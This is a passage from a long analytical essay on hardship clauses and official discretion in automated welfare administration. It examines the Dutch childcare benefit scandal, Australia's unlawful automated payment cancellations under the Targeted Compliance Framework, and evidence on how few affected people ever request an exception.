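In December 2020, the parliamentary committee concluded that the administrative courts had for years helped to maintain an extremely strict application of the rules, which the law did not require. Van Ettekoven, who quotes this conclusion, replies that the committee overlooked the judges' dilemma: they could not test the act against the constitution, article 26 was mandatory, and the law offered no usable exception. He also argues that the legislature wanted this strictness, since government and parliament assumed at the time that a parent would lose the benefit over even a small error.

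His defence is narrower than it first appears, because it covers only the reading of article 26. He concedes that the court could have read the Childcare Act differently in 2011, and that its choice was unfortunate in hindsight. It could have distinguished parents who had paid none of their own share from those who had paid part of it. It could also have asked why a payment was missing, for instance whether the agency had given the parent wrong information.

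Leo Damen, an emeritus professor of administrative law, also disputes that reading in *Ik was het niet, ik was het niet, het was de wetgever!* ("It wasn't me, it wasn't me, it was the legislature!", 2021). He points out that article 26 laid down what the claimant owed but did not oblige the agency to collect all of it. The explanatory memorandum of 2004 stated that the agency "can" recover overpaid money. Parliament added an express duty to recover in full only from January 2021, together with a hardship clause. Damen concludes that the agency had discretion all along, and that a law which already gives officials a choice needs no hardship clause.

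The constitutional lawyer Leonard Besselink also thinks that the harshness did not follow from the law, but for a different reason. According to Damen, Besselink relies on the words "the overpaid amount" in the same sentence of the 2004 memorandum to argue that the agency could reclaim the excess but not the whole advance. Damen objects that this depends on how the agency calculates the entitlement. If it sets Carla's entitlement at zero, the whole €12,000 is overpaid and Besselink's distinction does not help her. If it calculates the entitlement proportionately, only €400 is overpaid.

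Damen's reading of article 26 is plausible, but it did not persuade everyone who welcomed the 2019 rulings. The legal scholar Bert Marseille, whom Van Ettekoven quotes, praised the court for departing from the literal text but thought the legislature had probably meant to leave the agency no choice. There is much less disagreement about the Childcare Act, since even the president of the court accepts that it could have been read differently. That act accounts for nearly all of Carla's debt, so the committee's criticism is sound for parents like her. Article 26 matters more for someone who really has received far too much, such as a parent whose child left the centre in March while the advances continued until December. That parent would still owe a large debt after a proportionate calculation, and only a power to reduce the recovery could help.

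The missing clause also affected how judges read the rest of the law. In a standard ruling of June 2016, the court repeated that the claimant owed the full amount and added that the Awir had no provision allowing the agency to waive or reduce recovery. Damen argues that this absence was the only real support for the duty to collect everything. He considers it weak support, because parliament has no reason to add an exception to a power that is already discretionary.

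The drafting history supports the inference more than Damen allows. The government had removed a broad clause from its draft and declined advice to restore it, which suggests that it did not want officials making exceptions. The judges did not expressly rely on this history. Damen wonders whether they avoided it because the Council of State had itself given that advice, and citing it would have drawn attention to the Council's double role as adviser and judge.

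### Risk scores, group investigations and the officials who decided

Under the case law, a small shortfall could lead to a large debt, and officials looked harder for shortfalls in some families than in others. The tax authority scored benefit applications with a risk model that took into account whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and staff examined the applications with high scores. Any missing receipt could then be ruinous for the parent. Two parents with the same €500 shortfall could therefore fare very differently, because one of them might never be checked.

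Officials also investigated parents in groups. A team called CAF looked for fraud organised by intermediaries, including childminding agencies. When it suspected an agency, it also investigated the parents who used it. In the CAF 11 case, officials stopped families' benefits before establishing what each family had done. The Tweede Kamer memorandum attributes the distress in this and related cases to institutional bias, meaning that the organisation presumed parents had done something wrong.

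The National Ombudsman objected that people, not machines, made these decisions, an important correction to accounts that treat the affair mainly as a failure of algorithms. The model selected files, but officials asked for the documents, judged them inadequate and defended the outcome in court, so having a human in charge of the decision did not protect the parents in these investigations. The all-or-nothing rule did not depend on a computer either, and a clerk working by hand would have reached the same €12,000. Automation mattered because it let the agency pay advances to hundreds of thousands of parents without examining their claims first, and then select some of them for checks.

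### Which parents a broad clause could have helped

If parliament had kept the broad clause of the 2004 draft, Carla would have had a good case. The benefit is meant to make childcare affordable, her children really attended, and a repayment 24 times the missing sum does little to serve that purpose. If the agency had still refused her, the draft clause would have let her appeal to a court, and the judges could no longer have argued that the act gave no power to make exceptions. The council for the judiciary worried about such litigation, but it would probably have been the clause's main benefit, because it would have given courts a reason to examine the harshness years before 2019.

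The clause parliament adopted in 2020 would have helped Carla less. It covers only results the legislature did not foresee, and before 2019 the agency could have answered that the legislature intended to withhold the benefit from parents who broke the rules. Relief would also have required a policy rule from the finance ministry, at a time when its state secretary was telling parliament to expect less service and more fraud control. If the ministry had refused to make that rule, Carla could not have appealed.

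The Participation Act, the Dutch law on social assistance, offers some evidence of how judges might have applied a broader clause in the childcare benefit law. It requires municipalities to recover benefits from people who fail to report income, but lets them refrain for "urgent reasons". Van Ettekoven notes that the Central Appeals Tribunal, the highest court for social assistance, interprets these words strictly and leaves no room for a proportionality test of the recovery duty. He mentions a case in which the municipality of Wijdemeren demanded repayment from a woman whose mother had given her groceries. An exception in the statute therefore does not guarantee leniency, although the judges in the childcare cases might have read one more generously once they saw the law's effects, and the Rotterdam court presumably would have.

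Parents whose childminding agency had cheated would also have had a claim to leniency. They had not kept the required records, or had signed papers that someone else filled in, and the agency's bankruptcy left them with a debt they had not profited from. A fair-minded official could have used a hardship clause to reduce it, but only after accepting that the parent was a victim of the fraud. In the group investigations, officials started by assuming that parents had taken part in it.

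Some parents did not need an exception. If a family had paid its share and sent in the receipts, the law entitled it to the benefit, and an official who stopped the payments misapplied the law. These parents were in Bram's position. In March 2017, more than two years before it abandoned the all-or-nothing reading, the Council of State ruled in favour of parents in a CAF 11 case, and similar rulings followed. The government later recognised the two kinds of harm separately, with a compensation scheme for CAF 11 and comparable investigations alongside the hardship scheme for parents hurt by the strict rules.

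One form of leniency did exist during these years, and the way officials applied it gives reason to doubt that they would have used a broad hardship clause generously. Parents who could not repay at the standard rate could ask for a personal payment plan, but officials refused it to anyone whose debt they attributed to intent or gross negligence. Those parents had to repay the full amount within 24 months, which for Carla would have meant €500 a month. According to the Tweede Kamer memorandum, this could push people with low incomes and large debts below the subsistence level. An official who refused Carla an affordable payment plan because they considered her grossly negligent would hardly have cancelled her debt as a hardship. From July 2020 the government stopped refusing payment plans on these grounds. It announced that it would instead fine parents where the agency had proved intent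 or gross negligence.

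## Australian benefit cancellations and the discretion the computer left out

Until April 2022, Australian benefit officials had to cancel a job seeker's payment if the person repeatedly missed appointments or failed to meet other requirements without a good excuse. Parliament then changed the law to let officials decide against cancelling, an explicit choice of the kind that Dutch judges had for years failed to find in the childcare benefit law. The computer system went on cancelling payments as before, and over the next 27 months 964 people lost four weeks' income without any official having considered whether they should. The law met the first condition because it contained the exception, but the second condition failed because the system gave the exception no effect.

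### From a missed appointment to a cancelled payment

Unemployed Australians must look for work, attend appointments and complete other tasks to receive income support. For most of them, a government-contracted organisation known as a provider sets these tasks. Since July 2018, the Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised people who do not comply. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides on financial penalties. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the federal government, describes how the scheme works in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the first of two investigations.

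Suppose Dean is looking for work and starts in the Green Zone. If he misses an appointment without a valid reason, his provider records a demerit and he moves to the Warning Zone. After three demerits, the provider interviews him to check whether he is capable of meeting his requirements, and after five, Services Australia checks again. If it finds that he is not capable, his demerits return to zero. Otherwise he enters the Penalty Zone, where the first failure costs him one week's payment and the second costs him two. A third failure cancels his payment, and he then receives nothing for four weeks and has to apply again. In most cases, cancellation happens at the eighth failure, according to DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures*.

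Four weeks is a long time to go without JobSeeker, Australia's main unemployment benefit. In 2025 it paid between A$715 and A$837 a fortnight in all but exceptional cases, below the A$978 that researchers estimated as the poverty line for a single adult.

### The change from "must" to "may"

Section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 sets two conditions for these penalties. The person must have persistently failed to meet requirements and not shown a reasonable excuse for the latest failure. Before April 2022, the act said that the department's secretary "must" impose the penalty if both conditions were met. The amendment changed "must" to "may". Services Australia officials exercise the secretary's powers.

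The government's explanatory memorandum said that officials could now spare someone a penalty that would have no practical effect or was otherwise inappropriate. It gave the example of a job seeker who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day. Suppose Dean does this because he overslept, and it is his eighth failure. Under the old law he would have had to lose his payment because he had no reasonable excuse, but under the new law an official could decide that four weeks without income was too much for arriving a few hours late.

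The process for handling his case stayed the same.

| Question | What the law required from April 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Did Dean fail to meet a requirement? | A finding that he had | His provider reported the failure, and Services Australia investigated |
| Did he have a reasonable excuse? | An official's decision | An official spoke to him and decided |
| Is cancelling his payment the right response? | A further decision by the official | Nobody considered it |
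| Does he lose the payment? | Only if the official chose to cancel it | The computer cancelled it as soon as the official recorded the failure |

An official looked at each case, so these decisions were not fully automated. The officials also exercised real judgment on the question they did consider. According to the second investigation, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), Services Australia investigated 18,170 reported failures in the Penalty Zone between April 2022 and July 2024 and rejected 27% of them after talking to the job seeker, often because of illness or confusion about the requirement. A check for human involvement alone would have found it in every case. But once the official had rejected Dean's excuse, entering that finding in the computer also cancelled his payment.

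### How software can fetter a power

Courts in common-law countries do not allow an authority with a discretionary power to bind itself in advance in a way that stops it deciding each case individually. Lawyers call this fettering the discretion. The leading case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, decided in 1970 by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. The Board of Trade could give companies grants towards new equipment, but its policy was to refuse grants for items costing less than £25 each. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each, and the Board refused to contribute.

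British Oxygen lost its case. Lord Reid accepted that an authority with a great many similar applications may develop a policy so precise that it could be called a rule, provided it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. The Board had listened to the company before refusing. Australia's federal judicial review act of 1977 similarly lets people challenge a discretionary decision if the official applied a rule or policy without regard to the merits of the particular case.

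The department could therefore have adopted a firm policy of cancelling the payment after a third failure in the Penalty Zone in nearly every case, so long as officials would still consider someone like Dean. Dean could tell the official that he had turned up the same afternoon, but this could save his payment only if it amounted to a reasonable excuse, because there was no later step at which it could make a difference.

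*Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* (McCann, 2023) argues that although an algorithm is not itself a site of discretion, automation threatens to reduce the discretion that the legislature and the public expect people to exercise, by changing the relationships between the people around it. The Australian cancellations show that this can happen without anyone deciding on it. Somebody at the Board of Trade chose the £25 limit, and British Oxygen could ask the Board to depart from it, whereas nobody in Australia adopted a policy of always cancelling. The program had followed the law in 2018, and it began to fetter a discretion on the day parliament created one. McCann looks for the remedy in the system surrounding the algorithm, which fits these events because studying the program alone would not have revealed the fault.

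The Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations were unlawful. This is an opinion, not a court judgment, but the department (DEWR) accepted all the recommendations. In *Compensation for Detriment caused by Defective Administration*, its instructions to the staff who later reviewed the cases, the department concedes that the process "did not allow for appropriate discretion".

### How two agencies missed the change

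The department's policy staff did not expect the amendment to change anything. They thought it gave better legal support to the existing practice of immediately restoring a cancelled payment if officials accepted an excuse soon after the cancellation. In April 2021 they sent Services Australia a draft of the bill and said they did not want to change policies or processes. Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and called it "critically important" to discuss this and its other questions. After the agencies met on 27 April, the department wrote that it understood there were no effects on Services Australia, and the Ombudsman saw no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again. The bill, which contained many larger measures, went to parliament a month later.

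The department's policy team assumed the lawyers knew how the automated cancellations worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording meant. The department later told the Ombudsman that the amendments "were therefore never designed to support automation of decisions", although the decisions they governed had been partly automated since 2018.

Later checks did not find the mistake either. The department tested new software against its business rules, the instructions programmers follow to build the scheme into software. The agencies had not changed their processes after the amendment, so a program that cancelled payments automatically would still pass. Services Australia had a quality check for decisions that legislation did not support, and a team that investigated serious harm to customers. The Ombudsman thought neither was likely to catch the fault, because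 both agencies assumed the automatic cancellations were lawful.

In September 2023, external lawyers advising the department on another matter warned it about the cancellations. The department took almost six weeks to request formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024 without a public announcement. The Ombudsman considered that the department knew enough to act once it had the draft, and that by waiting it had passed the risk of an unlawful decision to job seekers. After the pause, another 45 people lost their payments automatically under section 42AM, which applies to people who fail to get back in touch with employment services within four weeks. The department did not pause cancellations under that section until 24 September.

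Parliament had added a safeguard that might have exposed the problem sooner. The 2022 act required the secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules on matters such as natural justice, transparency and freedom from bias in digital employment services. The department drafted one and consulted on it in 2022 and 2023. After the royal commission on Robodebt reported in July 2023, the secretary delayed the framework to wait for a government-wide policy on automated decisions. The Ombudsman said the secretary could have made the framework and revised it later. The act set no deadline, and by August 2025 the framework still did not exist.

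### Whether better management would have been enough

One could argue from this evidence that discretion was never properly tested, because parliament passed a sensible amendment and two badly coordinated agencies ignored it. The same could happen to any change in the law. If parliament had cut the period without payment from four weeks to two and nobody had told the programmers, the computer would have kept withholding four weeks' money, and nobody would have blamed the idea of shorter penalties. The Ombudsman's recommendations mostly address management. They include clearer roles in drafting legislation, annual training in administrative law and continuing checks that the system complies with the law.

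This explains the cause well, but a discretion requires more changes to a computer system than a new number does. A programmer can shorten the penalty by changing a value, whereas giving effect to "may" requires the agency to stop the automatic cancellation, put a further question to the official and allow time to answer it. Until the agency does this, the clause cannot help the people it is meant to protect, however generous its wording.

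The omission is also harder to detect than a wrong penalty period, which would appear in every affected file as two extra weeks. After the change to "may", the law still permitted each cancellation as a result, but each was unlawful because nobody had chosen it. An auditor who compared outcomes with the statute could have read all 985 cancellations without finding one that was clearly prohibited.

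Good managers would also have had to deal with a system that was hard to change safely. Two earlier software errors had kept 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone for too long. When the department fixed these errors in 2023, it introduced a third, which imposed 99 wrong penalties on 73 people. In a review completed in June 2025, the consultancy Deloitte found the system increasingly unstable and could not give assurance that its decisions were sound.

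The objection is right that managers could have prevented this failure. But a power to make exceptions is supposed to protect people when an agency's system produces bad results, and here that protection depended on the same agency building it into the same system. The amendment did not say what officials should consider when using the discretion. Parliament could have reduced the dependence on the agency by requiring officials to record why cancellation was the right response in each case. Someone would probably then have noticed that the system had nowhere to enter those reasons.

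### What the discretion might have changed

The department's attempt to compensate people gives a rough idea of how much the missing discretion mattered. Social security law offered no practical remedy because it limited back payments, so the department used a separate scheme for losses caused by defective administration. Reviewers used the old records to judge whether an official with discretion would probably have decided not to cancel the benefit. If so, the person received at least the lost benefit; otherwise, they could send in more information.

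By 1 December 2025 the department had recommended immediate compensation in 651 cases, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. The total was about A$936,000, an average of about A$1,440 per case. If the reviewers were right, an official who considered whether to cancel would have spared about two thirds of the 964 people.

That figure probably overstates what the discretion alone would have achieved, because the reviewers could use information that the original official never had. Many of the circumstances on their list, such as illness, homelessness and domestic violence, came from the existing rules on reasonable excuses, so in some cases they may have been correcting a poor decision about whether the person had a reasonable excuse. DEWR also describes the test differently on its website, saying it repaid people if the original decision had not taken account of all the relevant information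 in the records. An official might have considered that information and still cancelled the payment. Even so, the figure makes it hard to argue that the missing step was a formality.

The people affected were also more likely than other job seekers to belong to a disadvantaged group. First Nations people made up 46% of them, compared with an average of 16% of those using the provider-run service. Records showed that 24% of those affected had a vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy.

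The Ombudsman judged the compensation process unfair. The department reasoned that people had lost nothing through its error if an official would have cancelled their payments anyway. The Ombudsman replied that the cancellations were still unlawful, and objected to asking people to reconstruct their circumstances up to three years later. Dean would have to explain in 2025 what was going on in his life when he missed an appointment in 2022, and the department's first letter would not include the date of the cancellation. If he had borrowed money or paid late fees because of the cancellation, he would have to make a second claim.

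### The provider's part in the decision

All 964 people had a provider when they lost their payments, and the provider's decisions had contributed to the loss. Services Australia does not review demerits, so a job seeker who disputes one has to go back to the provider or complain to the department. Yet when the department checked providers' decisions between July 2022 and July 2024, it removed 17% of the recorded failures that had led to a job seeker entering the Penalty Zone. Like Bram with his joint account, a job seeker with a mistaken demerit needs someone to correct the error, in this case by deleting the demerit.

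The providers' records would also have limited how an official could use the discretion. The Ombudsman observed some of Services Australia's interviews and found the background information from providers minimal and generic. The result depended most on how well job seekers could speak up for themselves to a stranger. Between July and September 2024, Services Australia found that 51% of the 3,820 people it assessed could not meet the requirements their providers had set. In 60% of those cases, the main reason was something the person had not disclosed before. An official deciding whether to cancel a payment like Dean's would often have known little about the person beyond what he said on the telephone.

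Most of the scheme's interruptions to income happened well before section 42AF(2) applied. In 2023–24 providers suspended payments 1,373,295 times, affecting 734,220 people, while 6,895 people received financial penalties. People may eventually receive the suspended money, but someone with no savings can miss the rent in the meantime. In the Green and Warning Zones people have five business days to explain themselves before a suspension starts. In the Penalty Zone the suspension starts at once, and Services Australia rejected the reported failure in more than a quarter of the cases it went on to investigate. Even perfect use of the 2022 discretion would have come too late to prevent those suspensions.

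### The restart in late 2026

Cancellations under section 42AF(2) were still on hold in late October 2026. That August, the department's secretary, Simon Duggan, wrote in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that the government had committed to human involvement in key parts of the process and to the use of discretion where the law requires it. He expected these cancellations to resume in the first quarter of 2027.

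Other parts of the scheme returned sooner. On 26 October 2026 the department resumed cancellations under section 42AM and suspensions for people who refuse work, according to DEWR. The section 42AM group is much larger than the 964. Five welfare and legal organisations counted more than 80,000 such cancellations in a single year before the pause, in a joint statement published a week earlier (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*). Economic Justice Australia, a signatory, estimated that roughly 310,000 people had lost payments illegally.

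The department gives a different explanation for the errors under section 42AM. According to DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework*, an IT fault caused the system to generally cancel these payments too early between December 2020 and December 2025. The system counted the four weeks from the notice of the original failure instead of the later notice telling the person to get back in touch, which took about two days off the time allowed.

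The organisations also objected that the department was restarting penalties without the Digital Protections Framework. According to DEWR's *Digital Protections Framework and Section 40Y Guidelines*, the department consulted on a new draft in September and aims for the framework to take effect in 2027. That would be about five years after parliament required it. The chief executive of Economic Justice Australia wanted human beings to exercise discretion over all such payments, with enough time to understand each person's circumstances. But the Antipoverty Centre (2026) says in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* that the resumed rules allow payments to be cancelled without human oversight. For someone like Dean, much will depend on whether the official who rejects his excuse in 2027 has to answer a further question before the payment stops, and on how much time Services Australia gives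 the official to consider it.

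## Whether affected people reach an official

In Australia, officials spoke to some job seekers before the computer cancelled their payments, but someone who loses a benefit through a fully automated decision usually has to find an official themselves. A hardship clause can therefore prevent mass harm only if most of the people affected reach an official. Researchers have studied what happens to people who ask for an exception, but they know much less about those who never ask.

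### From a bad decision to relief

Anna, who lost her rent benefit over the money for her father's funeral, would have to get through five steps. She would have to notice that something is wrong, which is hard when the letter correctly states both her balance and the limit. She would also have to know that the law allows exceptions, apply for one, probably while short of money, and prove her case, perhaps with the funeral bill and her bank statements. An official would then have to grant the request. Bram would have more trouble noticing the problem, because he would need to know that the statute counts only his half of the joint account.

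Some people drop out at every step, and the losses multiply. Suppose a badly set rule harms 100,000 people and 40% of them know about the hardship clause. If 30% of those apply, the authority receives 12,000 requests, and if half of the requests succeed, it helps 6,000 people and the other 94,000 get nothing. An official who sees only the requests would think the clause helps half of the people harmed, when it helps about one in seventeen.

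If officials granted every request, they would help 12,000 people. If everyone knew about the clause and the application and approval rates stayed the same, 15,000 would get relief. As long as only 30% of those who know about the clause apply, the clause can help at most 30,000. To reach 90% of the people harmed, the authority would need awareness, application and approval rates of about 97% each.

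The rates also depend on how badly people are affected. Those who have lost the most have the strongest reason to apply, but they may also be the least able to. *Beschrijving en probleemanalyse van het toeslagenstelsel*, an official analysis of the Dutch benefits system, explains that the system's designers trusted citizens to understand the rules and supply the right information on time. But setbacks cause stress, which makes people think in the short term and lose sight of the larger picture. The analysis also cites the budgeting institute Nibud, which found that nearly 30% of people with varying incomes do not know whether they are entitled to benefits or other income support. The government advertises those benefits, so even fewer people are likely to know about an exception in the small print.

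### How three automated agencies handled requests

The most direct study of hardship clauses in automated administration dates from 2006. In *Digitale beschikkingsverlening en individuele rechtvaardigheid*, Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer asked whether such clauses could restore the individual judgement that computers had removed from the Dutch rent subsidy, child benefit and student finance schemes. They analysed documents, read five child benefit files and conducted ten interviews, nearly all with agency staff.

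They judged the agencies against eight requirements, seven of them from the Dutch General Administrative Law Act. The eighth, from a doctoral thesis by the legal scholar Groothuis, is that a human must decide the request. They included it because a program would judge the exceptions by the same kind of fixed rules that had made the exceptions necessary.

| Requirement | Rent subsidy | Child benefit | Student finance |
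|---|---|---|---|
| Officials examine all relevant facts and interests | Insufficient | Insufficient | Met |
| They decide within a reasonable time | Reasonably met | Met | Insufficient |
| They state the legal basis and the decisive interests | Met | Reasonably met | Reasonably met |
| They notify the people concerned properly | Met | Reasonably met | Met |
| They use the power only for its purpose | Met | Met | Met |
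| They avoid harm out of proportion to the aim | Met | Met | Met |
| Their reasons are correct, adequate and consistent | Insufficient | Insufficient | Reasonably met |
| A human being decides | Met | Met | Met |

The housing ministry issued about a million rent subsidy decisions a year, almost all by computer. Each applicant received a notice of the calculated amount and could invoke the hardship clause on a response form. An official then handled the request entirely by hand and could, for example, disregard the income of someone who shared the applicant's home. Officials worked from detailed instructions for known types of exceptions and passed unusual cases to a legal specialist.

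The ministry sent some applicants to a municipal safety-net scheme, and those who turned out not to qualify there waited another three months for a decision. People who had not sent all the right evidence at once, which was fairly common among older applicants, also waited another three months. Because the ministry wanted quick decisions, officials could not investigate every request thoroughly, and colleagues corrected some of the mistakes when applicants objected. Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer considered correcting mistakes this way unfair to the many people for whom a formal objection was too great a hurdle.

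The child benefit agency served almost two million people. Its law had no general hardship clause but allowed exceptions in several provisions, including those on fines, recovery and claims more than a year late. In most of the five files, the agency replied within about a month. But in all five, the possibility of an exception came up only after the person had objected to the first decision. Employees confirmed that they hardly looked at special circumstances before then, because they had no time.

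Student finance had the opposite problem. Part of a student's grant depended on the parents' income, and some parents refused to provide the figures. When the income form arrived blank or badly completed, the agency sent the student another form for asking that the parents' income be disregarded. The student had to show grounds such as a serious and irreconcilable conflict. Officials weighed all the circumstances and could accept less evidence than usual, for example from a student who could not document the break with her father because she had had no contact with him since she was two. This process took between six and 24 months, and a student who waits two years may have left the course by then.

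All three agencies explained their decisions mostly in standard blocks of text. In its letters, the student finance agency told applicants whether they met the conditions but not how the official had weighed the interests involved. An applicant refused this way can hardly tell whether better evidence would have changed the result.

Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer nevertheless called the clauses a reasonably adequate solution, mainly because people always handled the requests and could judge a case with more nuance than a program could. They warned that growing pressure for efficiency could undermine this, and saw signs of it in the hurried decisions and standard reasons.

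The researchers' conclusion covers only people who had already asked for an exception. They did not count how many people asked or how many succeeded, they interviewed no claimants, and none of their eight requirements concerns people who never apply. An agency that told nobody about its hardship clause could meet all eight if it handled the few requests it received well. The researchers noted that the child benefit agency failed to inform people, while the other two agencies offered the exception on a form. Tenants soon lost that offer because the government dropped the clause when the rent benefit replaced the subsidy in 2006.

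### How many people ask for an exception

In July 2020 a wider version of the benefits system's hardship clause took effect. Only ministers can use the clause, and they do so by making policy rules. *Hardheidsaanpassing Awir*, the government's assessment of how the change would work in practice, budgeted three full-time employees and €390,000 a year for it. The tax administration could not identify in advance who might qualify, so it would not write to anyone. It would mention the clause on the benefits website, and people would have to come forward themselves.

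If each of the three employees worked 200 days a year and spent one day on each request, they could handle 600 requests a year, or one for every 10,000 of the six million households the agency serves. However, a single request can lead to a policy rule that helps a whole group. For that to happen, someone in the group has to know that a citizen can ask a ministry for a new rule, which is much less obvious than being able to object to a decision.

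It is hard to establish how many people have made a hardship request. Dienst Toeslagen's annual report for 2025 lists 2.3 million telephone calls, about 25,000 objections and 1,607 complaints, but gives no figure for hardship requests. Without that figure, parliament cannot tell whether few people need the hardship clause or few know about it.

Figures on ordinary benefits give some idea of how people respond when they have to act. Ministerie van Financiën's *Stand van zaken Dienst Toeslagen* (2025), a letter to parliament, reports that an estimated 12% of those entitled to the healthcare benefit in 2021 did not claim it, nor did 11% of those entitled to the rent benefit. In the summer of 2025 the benefits agency wrote to more than 200,000 people who had probably missed out on the healthcare benefit for 2024. By November it had received more than 72,000 applications in response, a rate of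 about 35%. Notices in the agency's app get a smaller response. Ministerie van Financiën's *Stand van zaken Dienst Toeslagen* (2026) reports that about 2,500 people a week receive one about the healthcare benefit, and that 400 of them then log in to the portal where they can apply.

The letter campaign came close to ideal conditions, because the agency had selected the recipients from its own data and told each of them which benefit they might be missing. If an authority did the same for the 100,000 people in the example and 35% applied, it would help 17,500 of them at the same success rate. That is nearly three times as many as before, but more than four in five would still get no help. The response to a letter about a hardship clause could be higher, because people may have lost much larger sums, or lower, because they would have to argue that their case was exceptional.

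In the childcare benefit affair, almost everybody heard about the scheme, and some 69,600 parents came forward before registration closed at the start of 2024. The government had expected 28,000. By the end of 2025, when the agency had finished nearly all the full assessments, the recovery organisation employed the equivalent of 1,889 full-time staff, nearly four times the number first planned, although it also ran additional schemes for children and former partners. It had received 19,903 objections and dealt with 11,200 of them. Like the students in 2006, these parents reached the right office but then had to wait because officials were judging each case individually.

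### The "urgent reasons" exception

People also have little reason to apply for an exception that officials almost never grant. Dutch social security laws have long allowed agencies to choose not to recover a benefit for "urgent reasons". Don Ceder, a ChristenUnie member of parliament, had practised social security law for six years. In a debate on a new enforcement bill, recorded in Tweede Kamer's *Wet handhaving sociale zekerheid*, he said that appeals to urgent reasons almost never succeeded and that the exception no longer had any practical effect.

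Ceder gave no figures, and as a lawyer he would mostly have seen the cases that went wrong. But his account fits the strict interpretation that the Central Appeals Tribunal applied for years. A low success rate also reduces the number of requests, because advisers stop recommending an argument once they know it fails. The agency can then take the small number of requests as a sign that few people need the exception.

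He also described people who never get as far as making the argument. A person with a mild intellectual disability leaves the agency's letters unopened until the time limit for objecting has passed and the decision is final. The person notices the problem only when the authorities seize part of their income. The public legal advice desk refers them to a lawyer, who asks for a contribution to the fee, and the person then has two weeks to get the municipality to pay it. People who need a lot of help probably cannot manage all of these steps.

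The Central Appeals Tribunal later interpreted the existing law more leniently without any change to its text, as judges had also done in the childcare rulings of October 2019. According to Ceder, agencies must now treat urgent reasons as a hardship clause and ask whether the consequences of a recovery are proportionate to its aim. The bill under debate would write this into seventeen laws.

Ceder still feared that the exception could go unused again. Agencies issue most recovery decisions by computer, and he asked whether people would have to invoke urgent reasons themselves. The employee insurance agency, UWV, generally expects them to. If other agencies do the same, the more generous interpretation will mainly help people who already know about it.

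A person who does apply may still fail to prove their case. Under policy rules for the benefits agency, published in Staatscourant (2024), it counts as a special circumstance if someone met all the substantive requirements but lost a great deal over a small formal defect that can no longer be repaired, such as a missing signature on a contract. This does not apply if the person had the opportunity to repair the defect and did not do so after repeated requests. That seems fair to someone who was merely careless, but a client who does not open letters would be refused help for the same reason they need it, unless the official decides that they never had a real opportunity.

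### Better notices, simpler forms and own-motion review

These are arguably faults of administration, which an agency can correct without giving up hardship clauses. For example, the letters about the healthcare benefit led to tens of thousands of applications from people who had not claimed it. In June 2026 the benefits agency also began sending decision letters that set out more fully the data behind the calculation. If such a letter listed the savings that the program had counted, Bram could see that it had used the whole €40,000. Anna would learn less, because every figure in her letter would be correct.

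The 2006 study contains a good example of a simple form. The student finance agency offered an exception when a blank income form suggested that the student needed one, so the student did not have to discover the clause. But an agency can design such a form only for hardship it already expects. The student finance law allowed exceptions in many other situations, yet officials used the clause almost entirely to disregard parents' income. A hardship clause is supposed to cover circumstances nobody foresaw. Since a form cannot list these, it can at best include a blank space and a note that unusual circumstances count.

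An own-motion power goes further by letting the agency act without waiting for a request, so the affected person does not have to notice the problem, know the law or apply. Dienst Toeslagen is using this approach to compensate people harmed by past problems with the rent and healthcare benefits and the child budget. The agency knows who they are, so they do not have to register.

A 2024 trial with income data suggests how much difference this makes. The agency told 12,279 people that it would raise the income on their file unless they changed it themselves within two weeks. In response, 2,415 people entered a new figure and 44 refused the change. The agency then altered the income of 8,827 people, or 72% of the group, which is about twice the share of people who applied after the healthcare benefit letters.

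The trial also carried a risk, because the higher income figures reduced people's monthly advances. The aim was to spare them a large repayment later, and the people researchers interviewed liked the idea, but many did not remember seeing the change. The agency also mistakenly overwrote the figures of 136 people who had just corrected their own income. People who do not respond to an offer of help will not respond to a mistaken reduction either, so an own-motion power is much safer when the agency can use it only in the person's favour.

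Agencies can also act only on the information they have. Ministerie van Financiën explains that the benefits agency does not offer personal payment plans on its own initiative because it lacks the information to work out what a person can afford. Anna's records show a balance of €30,050 but do not mention a funeral. The agency could still write to everyone who is less than, say, €500 above the asset limit and ask whether there was a special reason. That would bring Anna to an official's attention without the agency having to guess what had happened to her.

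Ceder's amendment to the enforcement bill works similarly. It would require an agency to check for urgent reasons on its own initiative whenever it sought to recover more than three months' benefit. For someone who receives €1,300 a month, any demand above €3,900 would go to an official before the computer sent it. The sum is a crude measure of hardship, but the agency always knows it. The check would very probably have caught the €7,000 demand that the municipality of Wijdemeren sent to the woman whose mother bought her groceries. It would miss someone who cannot repay €2,000 and anyone wrongly refused a benefit, since a refusal creates no debt.

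Correction on an agency's own initiative works best when the fault lies in its own records, and a single report may then be enough. In February 2025 a citizen alerted the benefits agency to a wrong rent figure. The agency discovered that it had failed to process rent changes for certain homes, mostly student housing, in some cases for several years. Landlords had reported the changes, but their software could not record the correct type of housing, so the benefits system did not apply them. Most of the affected tenants had probably received too little. The agency corrected the rents of about 7,900 homes and set out to revise the benefits of 7,250 people without requiring them to apply.

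This case is an exception to the pattern of people dropping out at every step, because one person's report helped thousands. The hardship clause played no part in it. The tenants needed a correct calculation and got one because somebody at the agency looked for the cause of the error instead of just changing one rent. However, the agency corrected only 2024 and 2025. It had no complete and reliable data for earlier years, could not have processed them in bulk, and did not want to send out new repayment demands. A student who had received too little since 2021 therefore got nothing from the correction for the first three years.

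## Whether officials depart from a bad result

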